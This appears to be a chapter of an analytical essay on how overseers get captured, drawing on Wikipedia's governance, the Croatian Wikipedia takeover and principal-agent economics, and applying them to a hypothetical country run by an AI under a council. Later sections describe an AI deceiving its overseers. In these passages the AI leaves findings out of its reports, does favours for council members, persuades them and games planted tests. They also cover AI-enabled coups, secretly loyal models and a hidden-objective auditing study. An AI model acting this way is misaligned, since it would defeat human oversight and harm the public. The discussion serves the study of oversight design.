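The English edition's highest elected body is the Arbitration Committee. It makes final decisions on serious disputes about conduct, hears appeals from people others have blocked or banned, and can take away an administrator's tools, according to Wikipedia's draft arbitration policy. It does not rule on what articles should say. Its 15 members serve staggered two-year terms, with seven seats up for election one year and eight the next. A candidate needs 60 per cent support for a full term and 50 per cent for a one-year term, according to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee election rules. This staggering protects less against a takeover than the single yearly vacancy suggested for the council of nine, because a faction that won all eight seats in one election would immediately have a majority.

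Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, appointed the first members of its Arbitration Committee in 2004. He later appointed members after yearly elections that he did not consider binding, and he kept the power to overturn the committee's decisions. He expected to use this power almost never, and compared it to the Queen's power to dissolve Parliament against its wishes. According to Wikipedia's own account, a community referendum removed Wales's power in May 2023. Editors may have found it easier to remove because he had expected to use it so rarely.

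Public records may not show that one person is running several accounts, known as sockpuppets, to win votes. To detect this, a few trusted editors called checkusers can see private connection data, such as the internet addresses from which an account edits. The same data might help a government find a dissident. On the English edition, the Arbitration Committee grants and withdraws this access. It also controls Oversight, a tool that can hide text even from administrators.

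An Ombuds Commission investigates misuse of both tools, and breaches of the privacy policy, across all editions. According to The Signpost (2025), it had 12 members in 2025 and an observer from the stewards, elected volunteers with powers across the editions. The Foundation appoints the commission, so its members do not owe their posts to the checkusers they investigate. They can find that a checkuser looked up a rival's data without good reason, but their remit does not extend to administrators who falsify history on their edition.

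The Foundation can ban a person from every edition. It had banned 93 users this way since 2012, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). The latest seven were from mainland China, and their case involved election canvassing and fears that someone might extort or persecute volunteers who had access to personal data.

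| Office | Who chooses it | What it can do | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Editors, by discussion or election | Block people, delete and lock pages | Arbitration Committee, or editors by recall |
| Arbitration Committee | Editors, in yearly elections | Give final rulings on conduct | Editors, at the next election |
| Checkusers | Arbitration Committee | See private connection data | Arbitration Committee, after complaints to it or the Ombuds Commission |
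| Ombuds Commission | The Foundation | Investigate misuse of private data | The Foundation |
| The Foundation | Trustees, some of whom editors help to choose | Ban people from every edition | Its trustees |

These are the English edition's offices, and smaller editions often have no arbitration committee. The chain of oversight ends with the Foundation's trustees, but editors vote on some of the board's seats.

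Editors can also ban someone by consensus without going through any of these offices. In June 2026 they banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder and a long-standing critic, after he had publicised his proposal for greater diversity of viewpoint to 93,000 followers on X. Hassan reports in *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site* that the stated reasons included canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to sway an internal vote. Sanger complained that there had been "no dispassionate judge, no jury". The rule against canvassing is useful because without it anyone with a large following could swamp a discussion among a few dozen people. But the editors who applied it to Sanger belonged to the community he was criticising, which gives his complaint some force.

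### Do early leaders entrench themselves?

The sociologist Robert Michels argued early in the twentieth century that membership organisations turn into oligarchies as they grow, with a few early members monopolising authority and their interests diverging from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this "iron law" on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that applied Wikipedia's model to other subjects. They analysed every edit from the company's founding in 2004 to April 2010 and compared each wiki's administrators week by week as the number of contributors rose.

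If Michels was right, larger wikis should appoint new administrators less readily, and existing administrators should do more of the administrative work and more often undo experienced contributors' edits. Shaw and Hill found all three patterns. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors went with odds of a new appointment 0.81 times as high. If the logarithm is natural, the odds in any given week would be nearly 40 per cent lower on a wiki with 100 contributors than on one with 10. A 1 per cent rise in accounts went with 3 per cent more administrative edits by administrators, after allowing for the total amount of such work. It also went with 5 per cent more reversals of experienced contributors' edits by administrators.

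The third result is the most worrying, because the people whose work the administrators undid were mostly not vandals or novices. This could still be innocent if, for example, mature wikis have stricter standards. A wiki with enough administrators also has less need of new ones. Shaw and Hill measured behaviour and had to infer motives from it. Some of their wikis looked more democratic than others, so growth does not make oligarchy inevitable, but founders should probably expect it if they do nothing to prevent it.

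### How a small group took over the Croatian edition

Croatian Wikipedia shows how far entrenchment can go. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but in 2003 editors began to build a separate encyclopedia in each language alongside the existing Serbo-Croatian one. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses 15 interviews with editors, administrators and people who work across the editions to reconstruct what followed.

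The founding editors of Croatian Wikipedia gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. One of them was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat, so nobody could become an administrator without his goodwill. Another gathered what a steward called a personality cult. He moved discussion to private channels on Discord and Telegram and arranged for friends to become administrators and checkusers. The group agreed on positions in private and then presented them to everyone else as settled.

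Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp". Jasenovac was a concentration and extermination camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The article gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as the work of historians. Administrators cited a policy against hate speech to block an editor who pointed out the far-right bias. They also repeatedly deleted edits on gay and lesbian subjects over points of style.

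An assessment that the Foundation commissioned from an outside expert and published in 2021 calls this "project capture". The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that the assessment describes the group as real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies who held de facto control from 2011 to 2020. Editors had begun complaining around 2007, so the trouble lasted about 13 years.

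Internal remedies failed because the group controlled each of them. Editors could have voted the administrators out, but the edition had no written procedure for removing one, and the group used sockpuppets in discussions and elections. The checkusers who were supposed to expose sockpuppets were the group's friends, and according to the steward, one of them fabricated data to protect himself. Editors who protested risked being blocked, and there was no agreed policy on when administrators could block people. Many gave up and left, which made the group's majority more secure.

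Appeals beyond the edition did little better. In 2013, editors documented the abuses in a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, the site where the editions coordinate. The discussion led to no decision that the Croatian administrators had to obey. The Foundation's assessment, quoted in *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), identifies the "evident failure" of this procedure, and the lack of any other route, as a significant weakness in how the whole movement governs itself.

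In November 2020 another discussion on Meta-Wiki imposed a global ban on the group's leader, an administrator known as Kubura, who according to one participant had an "army of socks" (extra accounts run by the same person). Other members of the group lost their powers. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones attributes it to the discussion, and Kharazian and colleagues say volunteers did most of the clean-up. The Foundation's main contribution was the assessment, which the expert began three months after the ban. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded that it had not adequately understood some of the risks.

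The assessment recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their rules with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and consider merging with them. Its author thought the split into separate editions had let people sort themselves by political outlook, depriving each edition of the disagreement that usually keeps articles balanced. He also warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names. Former editors returned and began rewriting articles, and one told Kharazian and colleagues that "you can actually work now". The blocking policy, however, was still only a proposal in October 2022.

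### The Serbian edition and its 2026 bans

Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which was about as attractive a target for nationalists but seemed to have avoided capture. The Serbian edition's founders shared power early. Anyone who edited for a month could become an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This produced a politically mixed group, which one editor described as split 50-50 between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also wrote rules for removing administrators and barred new accounts from voting for them. A local nonprofit chapter brought some outside scrutiny. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that openness and formal rules work best together, and that an edition lacking both is most vulnerable to capture.

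This reading is plausible, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month from 2016, while the Croatian edition averaged 181. Only four of the 15 interviewees worked mainly on the Serbian edition, and they may have been inclined to think well of it.

Then, on 30 March 2026, the Foundation banned at least six of the Serbian edition's administrators and most active editors. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Foundation, as usual, gave no public reasons, and that three more administrators gave up their powers soon afterwards. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but an experienced editor told the newspaper that the six did not seem to be connected and included both supporters and opponents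 of the government. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a second capture.

The volunteers' case against the Croatian administrators was public, so anyone could check it, but it took seven years from the first request for comment to the ban. The Foundation can act without waiting for a consensus, but because it works in secret, the remaining editors have to guess what they must not do. It has a good reason for secrecy, since people who report abuse may face reprisals, and even the expert who wrote the Croatian assessment stayed anonymous. In November 2026 the Foundation banned an Italian contributor, and The Signpost understood that he had received no warning.

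A strong community can sometimes force the Foundation to explain itself. In 2019 the Foundation banned Fram, an administrator on the English edition, for a year without publishing its evidence. After administrators resigned in protest, it let the Arbitration Committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban. The Serbian edition has only ten active administrators left for about 704,000 articles and would find it much harder to resist like that.

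### What carries over to an AI that governs

The Croatian group needed surprisingly few posts, because control over appointments and the evidence of cheating was enough to disable the other checks. The model arrangement has the same two weak points. If one faction of the council picked the staff who read the reservoir gauges, farmers who suspected false readings would have to complain to that faction's allies. Someone outside the council should therefore appoint the people who investigate it, as is done for the Ombuds Commission, and their remit should cover more than the misuse of data. The assembly should also set the rules for removing a council member before anyone wants to remove one, since a captured council would never agree to such rules.

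The rescue of the Croatian edition is harder to copy because it came from outside. Hundreds of other editions had their own editors and administrators, whom the group could not block, and the Foundation still controlled the servers. An AI that governed one country might likewise leave neighbouring countries outside its control, though they could not switch off its government's powers. If it governed the whole world, there would be nobody outside to appeal to.

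Wikipedia can also tolerate slow correction better than a government can. An editor can restore the last good version of an article in seconds, and much of the clean-up of the Croatian Wikipedia consisted of rewriting. In the drought, restoring last week's canal settings would not revive the crops. Even on Wikipedia, though, some harm is permanent, since readers spent years with a false account of Jasenovac and later edits cannot undo that.

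Wikipedia's contributors can also leave and start a rival site, since the licence lets anyone copy the articles. In 2002 many Spanish contributors did so, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising, and Wales ruled advertising out. The threat of leaving works only if enough people go together and readers follow. Disaffected Croatian editors could use the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one of them called a refuge, but few readers knew it existed, and their departure helped the editors who stayed. Farmers in the valley would be in a weaker position because they could not copy the reservoir and would lose it if they moved away.

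An administrator can usually understand the material as well. Anyone who reads Croatian can compare the article on Jasenovac with the historians it cites, whereas the council may be unable to follow the AI's hydrology. Machine-written text has strained Wikipedia's volunteers even though they can understand it. In March 2026 the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting and translation, partly to spare volunteers the cleanup. By April, according to Bluerasberry and colleagues, the edition had a record low of 411 active administrators, or about one for every 17,000 articles. The editors kept their workload manageable by refusing most machine-written text, but a country that had handed its water supply to an AI could not do the same.

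## How overseers are captured

On Croatian Wikipedia, a group of friends escaped correction by deciding who became an administrator and who investigated cheating. If an AI governed a country, at least four parties would have a reason to capture the council of nine. The company that built the AI might want the council to overlook its faults, and politicians might want the council to veto their opponents' projects. Some council members might want to run it for their own ends. And if the AI's goals differed from the public's, the AI would benefit from an inattentive council. A rule that stops one of them may not stop another, because they use different means.

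### What each captor can offer or threaten

A company seldom needs to bribe its overseers. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes bribes as uncommon and the hope of a later job as a more pervasive influence on regulators. It quotes a former American assistant secretary of defence, who warned that an officer who controls a contractor too strictly may spoil his chances of a second career in industry. The prospect of a job can influence the officer without anyone making him an offer, so there is no offer to detect. The people best able to judge an AI that runs public affairs would often have to look for their next job at the company that built it or at a rival.

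A company can also make an overseer's life easier by not criticising her in public. The sociologist Michel Crozier saw a similar exchange in a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, as Tirole reports in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). Foremen usually sided with their workers against management and got calmer workshops in return.

Politicians control what an oversight body needs to survive. Laffont and Tirole point out that the US Congress can abolish an agency, narrow its powers, cut its budget or hold embarrassing investigations into it. A legislature needs these powers to deal with a bad regulator, but it can also use them to intimidate a good one. An irrevocable trust could protect the council's salaries, but it wouldn't stop a minister from ordering a tax investigation of a member's family. Companies can also influence overseers through politicians, by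 funding the politicians' campaigns or reminding them how many voters the company employs.

A faction inside the council can capture it without money or help from ministers. Five of the nine members can agree, perhaps sincerely, on which of the AI's plans get a close look. Five engineers who trained under the same professor might approve a dam without asking whether people in the valley want one, and none of them would feel captured. A company can benefit from a shared outlook in the same way, because overseers who have spent their careers in its industry already see most problems as its managers do.

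The AI is in the strongest position to capture the council, because the council learns most of what it knows from the AI. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator is worth bribing because it knows something that Congress does not. The AI would often not need to bribe anyone, since it could leave the awkward fact out of its report. If the council found out anyway, the AI could do favours for members at public expense, such as repairing the canal in one member's home district first.

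### The price of an honest overseer

In Tirole's model, a principal, such as a factory owner, wants good work from an agent, such as a machine operator. The owner cannot check every piece, so she hires a supervisor to check a sample and report how many are faulty. If the supervisor and the operator cannot make private deals, she can get honest reports cheaply. She pays the supervisor a flat wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and cuts the operator's pay when the report is bad. If they can make private deals, the flat wage no longer works, because the operator pays the supervisor to report fewer faults. Both of them gain, and the owner pays for uninformative reports.

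Laffont and Tirole calculated how much the principal must pay the supervisor to report honestly in that case. Call S the amount the agent gains if the supervisor hides a bad finding. The agent will spend up to S on a bribe, but the bribe is worth less than that to the supervisor, because he risks prosecution and a gift such as a free holiday is worth less to him than it costs the agent. If he receives a fraction t of the value, the best bribe he can get is t times S, so the principal must promise him at least that much for reporting the bad finding.

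Suppose S is 100 and t is 0.6. The agent can spend at most 100, the value of the secret, and 60 of that reaches the supervisor, so a reward of 60 is enough. If the reward were only 50, the agent could match it by spending 83 (50 divided by 0.6) and still gain 17.

The supervisor must get this reward only when he reports a bad finding. A salary increase of 60 that he keeps whatever he reports does nothing, unless exposure would cost him his job. In Laffont and Tirole's model he can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A real overseer paid 60 for every fault he reported might invent faults, and a council paid a bonus for each veto would veto too often.

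*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers another deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. This is harder to prove because there is no hidden finding to uncover, and a council member who took such a payment would just ask fewer questions.

Laffont and Tirole propose making the secret less valuable. For example, a contractor might be able to dig a canal for 100 if the rock is soft and 200 if it is hard. If the government pays a fixed 200 for hard rock, a contractor with soft rock gains 100 when the inspector keeps quiet. If it instead pays half of the 200 plus half of what he spends, he receives 150 and gains only 50, so the reward for an honest inspector falls from 60 to 30. But contractors then keep only half of what they save, so they have less reason to dig cheaply.

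In this model, rival lobbies can push an overseer in the same direction, so their rivalry may not keep it honest. When Congress does not know a polluting firm's true costs, the firm profits and Congress settles for a lower output. Neighbours who dislike the pollution therefore benefit too, and both groups would pay the agency to stay silent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the government cannot close the firm. Still, something similar could happen in the drought. The AI's maker would want to hide a faulty gauge, and residents of the capital might not want anyone to find it if the fault was sending them the valley's water. The farmers would gain from the truth, but groups like theirs have no influence in the model because bribes can only buy silence.

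### When the stake is a whole country

The reward becomes unaffordable as S grows. Suppose a country has a yearly income of 1,000 billion, and hiding one finding about the AI would let somebody divert 5 per cent of it for 20 years. Ignoring interest, S is 1,000 billion. With t at 0.6, the reward would have to be 600 billion, more than half the country's yearly income. If any of the nine members could publish the finding alone, the captor would have to bribe all of them, and none could expect more than about 67 billion. But no legislature would promise nine people 67 billion each. A government that had promised it would be tempted not to pay, and the overseers would know that.

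Bans on later jobs, checks on members' finances and long prison sentences help a lot because they make bribery more expensive, which lowers t. In the example, the reward falls to 10 billion if t is 0.01, and to 100 million if t is 0.0001, which a rich country could pay.

It is hard to keep t that low, however, because the cost of a side deal is not fixed. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, models this cost as depending on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision, among other things. Much of the cost comes from fear of punishment. An overseer has less to fear from taking a bribe the closer the prize comes to total power, because a captor who ends up controlling the country also controls its courts.

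Favours cause a similar problem. A canal that costs 10 may be worth 30 to a council member who loves her home valley, which would make t equal to 3. Laffont and Tirole assume that what the overseer receives is always worth less to her than it costs the giver. That is reasonable for a firm that has to disguise its payments, but less so for an AI that decides where the canals go and spends public money on them.

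Lowering t does nothing about threats or persuasion, because neither involves a payment. An overseer who expects to lose 500 by speaking, perhaps because someone has threatened to ruin her, would need a reward of at least 500 to make up for it. One who sincerely believes that the AI's plan is good is not hiding any bad findings, so a reward for reporting them gives her no reason to act differently.

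The captor faces a serious difficulty because nobody can enforce a bribe in court. Tirole expects secret deals to hold best between people who deal with each other for years, because each can punish the other for cheating. A captor who has just taken over a country no longer needs the overseer, so the overseer should doubt that the captor will pay. A long series of small favours is therefore easier to arrange than one enormous bribe.

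Tirole's argument therefore favours short postings and outside auditors, which conflicts with the nine-year terms suggested for the council. Those terms shield members from politicians, but they also give the company and the AI nine years to win members over. The right length depends on which of these influences is more dangerous. I expect that even a short posting would give an AI that talks to the council every day plenty of time to win members over.

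### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence that different incentives can make overseers honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules already included some sensible safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet the going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

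*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly chose half of the eligible plants in each of two regions, out of 473 in total, to follow new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. From the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

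Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard, often by placing it just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and their reports showed the same difference, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

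The parts of the reform were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. In terms of Tirole's model, random assignment and central payment meant that a plant could no longer reward an auditor in the usual way, by rehiring him. The repeat readings made it riskier to hide a bad result. The experiment's findings are encouraging because the old safeguards, which left the plant in charge of the auditor's income, had largely failed.

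The council could copy the assignment and payment rules for its own inspectors, but repeat readings would be harder to copy. In Gujarat a second agency could measure the same pollutant at the same plant with its own equipment. Nobody can measure whether it was fair to cut off the valley, and in a country that an AI governs, the AI might run the second set of gauges as well as the first. The regulator in Gujarat wanted accurate reports and helped to design the reform, so the experiment shows how an honest principal can get the truth from corruptible inspectors. It offers little help if the principal has been captured.

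### Persuasion by the AI

An AI might also win over the council by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

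| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

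The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When held to human length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

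In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions or any effect on donations.

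Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers, not trained overseers, and the volunteers gave opinions on policies they would never have to answer for. Council members would have more time, expert help and a duty to give reasons, which should make them harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Council members would also know they were talking to an AI, but earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

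Other differences would help the AI. It would talk to the council for years, and would know how each member had voted and which arguments had persuaded her. The study leaves open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The AI also would not need to persuade every member. If the council were about to veto a plan by five votes to four, changing one member's mind would save it.

The council could insist on short, slow messages, the only change that closed the gap. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, who moved people by nearly 10 points, and the council would lose information it needs. Its members also need to be open to persuasion, because a council that never changed its mind after hearing from the AI would judge the drought plan no better than one that always did.

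### Overseers who seize power

Overseers may also use the AI to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need helpers. Soldiers must carry out orders, officials must run the ministries and workers must keep the economy going, and a ruler will fall if enough of them refuse to obey. OpenAI's directors met such a refusal in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems could do all this work, a ruler would not need anyone's consent. Strikes would lose their force, and a new ruler could replace even the friends who had helped him.

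Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. In the most open one, AI systems are loyal to whoever heads an institution. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Some robots would then carry out an illegal order. In the second, the head of an AI company has its AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to the models it helps create. Inspectors could easily miss this if the company's technology were far ahead of theirs. In the third, a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, spread propaganda and hack into other people's weapons. They might need only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

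All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require that institutions such as governments and armies already use it. A world-managing AI would meet both conditions. The council in the model arrangement cannot give the AI orders, but five members could get almost the same result by vetoing every plan they had not agreed to in private. If the assembly then tried to dismiss them, they would need somebody to cancel its session and keep protesting farmers away from the building. Human officials might refuse. An AI might refuse too, depending on how its makers had trained it to treat improper orders from its lawful overseers.

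Corrigibility makes capture harder to prevent. If the AI accepts every correction from the council, the public is protected from a bad AI but exposed to a bad council. Letting the AI decide which orders are proper gives some protection from the council, but it also lets the AI decide when humans may correct it. Forethought recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such rules leave less to the AI's judgement than having it decide whether each order is good, but it would still have to interpret the law during a constitutional crisis, when even lawyers disagree.

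Forethought concedes that a determined leader might also remove the safeguards first. But it replies that no single person can remove some of them, such as terms of service that the AI's developer enforces by technical means, and that many leaders will never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and cannot easily have humans control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but the public would lose control whether the plotter or the AI took power.

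*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, includes a safety body that acquires this kind of power. The scenario is presented as an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026). According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), a podcast summary, the government then brings outside oversight into the company, which switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. The resulting superintelligence is aligned with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

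The oversight succeeds technically in this story, which makes the committee so powerful. Its members no longer check the AI on anyone else's behalf, because the AI now does what they want. They are company leaders and officials, two of the groups with most to gain from capturing an overseer. The two groups might restrain each other while their interests differ, but if they agreed, no assembly could dismiss them. Even a very powerful committee looks attractive compared with the race ending. People who mainly fear the AI will therefore tend to accept a small group that can act quickly, while people who mainly fear the group will want to spread control more widely, even if this slows the response to a dangerous AI.

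## Ways to check the checkers

Nobody can dismiss the Oversight Committee in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. Giving another body that power would help only until someone trying to capture the committee targeted that body instead. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in firms, and have found ways to avoid an endless chain of checkers. Each relies on assumptions, some of which fail when the party being checked is an AI that runs a country.

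### Why there is a regress

Four claims about checking all look reasonable:

- Anyone who could gain by cheating needs a checker.
- Nobody can check herself.
- Nobody can check a person who checks her, even through intermediaries.
- The number of people is finite.

If the number of people is finite, the chain from the AI to its checker, then to that checker's checker, and so on must either end with somebody who has no checker or return to somebody already in the chain. In the model arrangement, it runs from the AI to the council of nine and then to the assembly of 150, where it ends because nobody checks the assembly.

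Anyone who wants to end the regress of checkers therefore has to say which claim to give up. An owner who loses her own money when staff cheat may not need a checker. Officials may be able to check one another in a circle. Planted tests and random re-checks still leave someone unchecked at the top, but they reduce what that person has to do, perhaps enough that she can do it in public.

### An owner who bears the gains and losses

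*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, uses the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can see how much they load together, but not how hard each man lifts, so each is tempted to slack. They could pay a monitor to watch them, but the monitor might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz propose letting the monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid.

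Suppose the team earns 1,000 a day and wages come to 800, so the monitor keeps 200. If she dozes and earnings fall to 950, she keeps 150 and bears the whole loss. On a flat wage she would have lost nothing. Alchian and Demsetz also give her the right to hire and dismiss team members and to sell her position. The right to sell gives her a reason to care about future earnings, because her position sells for less if the team is badly run.

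This works if the gains and losses can be measured in money, they fall on the monitor, and she can afford the losses. The company that built a world-managing AI would fail the second condition, because it would collect the fees while the farmers in the valley would bear the loss if their crops failed. A law could make the company compensate them, but a company worth 1 trillion that causes 10 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it.

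Tying the council's pay to the country's fortunes would not work much better. Suppose national income is 1,000 billion and each member receives a millionth of it, or 1 million a year. A bad decision that costs the country 10 billion would cost her only 10,000, which anyone trying to capture the council could easily make up. National income is also a poor measure of what the council should protect, since cutting off the valley might raise national income.

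The public as a whole bears all the gains and losses, which is a good reason to put it at the end of the chain. But in a country of 10 million people, the same blunder costs each person 1,000, and one person is unlikely to prevent it by spending a week reading water plans. An assembly makes each member's effort count for more, since she has one vote in 150. But she would still lose only 1,000 from the blunder, so she would come out ahead if she took a bribe of 2,000 to allow it. The assembly may be trustworthy because its members are hard to identify in advance, serve briefly and care about their neighbours, but Alchian and Demsetz's argument does not show that it is.

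### Checkers who watch one another

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. Rules need enforcers, and enforcers have interests too, so he titled his Nobel lecture after Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?" One possible answer is for the guards to check one another in a circle, with no one at the top.

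Suppose Ann watches Ben, Ben watches Carla and Carla watches Ann. Any of them would gain 10 by cheating, and a watcher who reports a cheat loses 2 in trouble and bad feeling. Anyone the others find guilty loses 30, and failing to report counts as an offence. If Ann expects the others to follow these rules, she won't cheat, because she would gain 10 and lose 30. She will also report Ben if he cheats, because she would lose 2 by reporting him and 30 by staying silent. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Carla, so the three don't need an overseer above them.

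However, the same rules allow a corrupt circle. If Ann expects the others to ignore reports, she gains 10 by cheating and would lose 2 by reporting, without stopping anyone. If everyone expects the same, everyone cheats and keeps quiet, and their expectations prove correct. Something like this happened on Croatian Wikipedia, where friends held the posts that were supposed to expose one another. Formal rules cannot determine which circle a country gets, because that depends on what people expect. It is easier to maintain an honest circle than to repair a corrupt one.

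The circle also needs members who can see what the others do and who have roughly equal power. Carla must know what Ben did, or she cannot tell whether Ann should have reported him. Courts, auditors, a council and an assembly might manage this if each had its own sources of information. If the AI supplied all their information, even honest members could stay silent because they had seen nothing to report.

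The AI itself could instead watch the assembly. It would probably be good at spotting secret payments to members. But it would then hold a file on everyone who oversees it, while they saw only what it showed them. A member with something to hide would have a strong reason not to vote against it. The AI should therefore report suspected misconduct to a court that can demand the evidence, and should have no part in deciding who stays in office.

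### Planted faults

If a worker always works because he expects to be watched, a monitor who stays at home and reports that he is working will always be right. Once the worker realises this, he has no reason to work. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) solves the problem by having the principal secretly tell the worker to slack now and then. The principal knows when she did this, so she can tell from the monitor's reports whether the monitor was looking, without having to watch the monitor.

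Suppose a proper look costs the monitor an hour's pay, and the principal plants a fault in one check out of 100. A bonus of 120 hours' pay for each planted fault the monitor finds is worth 1.2 hours' pay per check on average, which is more than looking costs. A monitor could also collect the bonus by reporting a fault every time without looking, so false alarms need a fine. A fine of two hours' pay would cost that monitor about two hours' pay per check, more than the average bonus. The principal can also plant faults less often and raise the bonus in proportion, which keeps the average cost the same and means the principal only very rarely has to order the worker to slack.

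Airport security already tests its screeners with fake threats. The software in many X-ray machines inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Undercover testers also carry banned items through checkpoints. According to American news reports in 2015, screeners missed mock explosives or weapons in 67 of 70 such tests. Ordinary statistics on confiscated items would not have shown this failure.

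AI researchers have used planted faults to test auditors of AI systems. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but could not inspect its internal workings or training data. Four teams is a small number, but the result suggests that planted faults can test whether auditors have enough access as well as whether they are diligent.

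Council members could face similar tests. A few times a month, staff of the assembly would slip a flawed plan among the real ones and withdraw it before anyone carried it out. This would show whether members read what they sign, which is useful when they handle hundreds of decisions. It depends on conditions that are harder to meet than in an airport:

- The worker must not warn the monitor. If the AI writes the flawed plans, it knows which they are. It could make them easy to spot, so that members pass every test and come to trust their own judgement of the real plans.
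- The flaw must resemble a real one. If people write the flawed plans, members can practise only on mistakes that people are able to invent. They would get no practice on the mistakes that matter most, the ones only the AI could make.
- Somebody must be able to tell a false alarm from a discovery. A member who objects to a plan with no planted flaw may have found a real one, and a fine would teach her to keep quiet next time.

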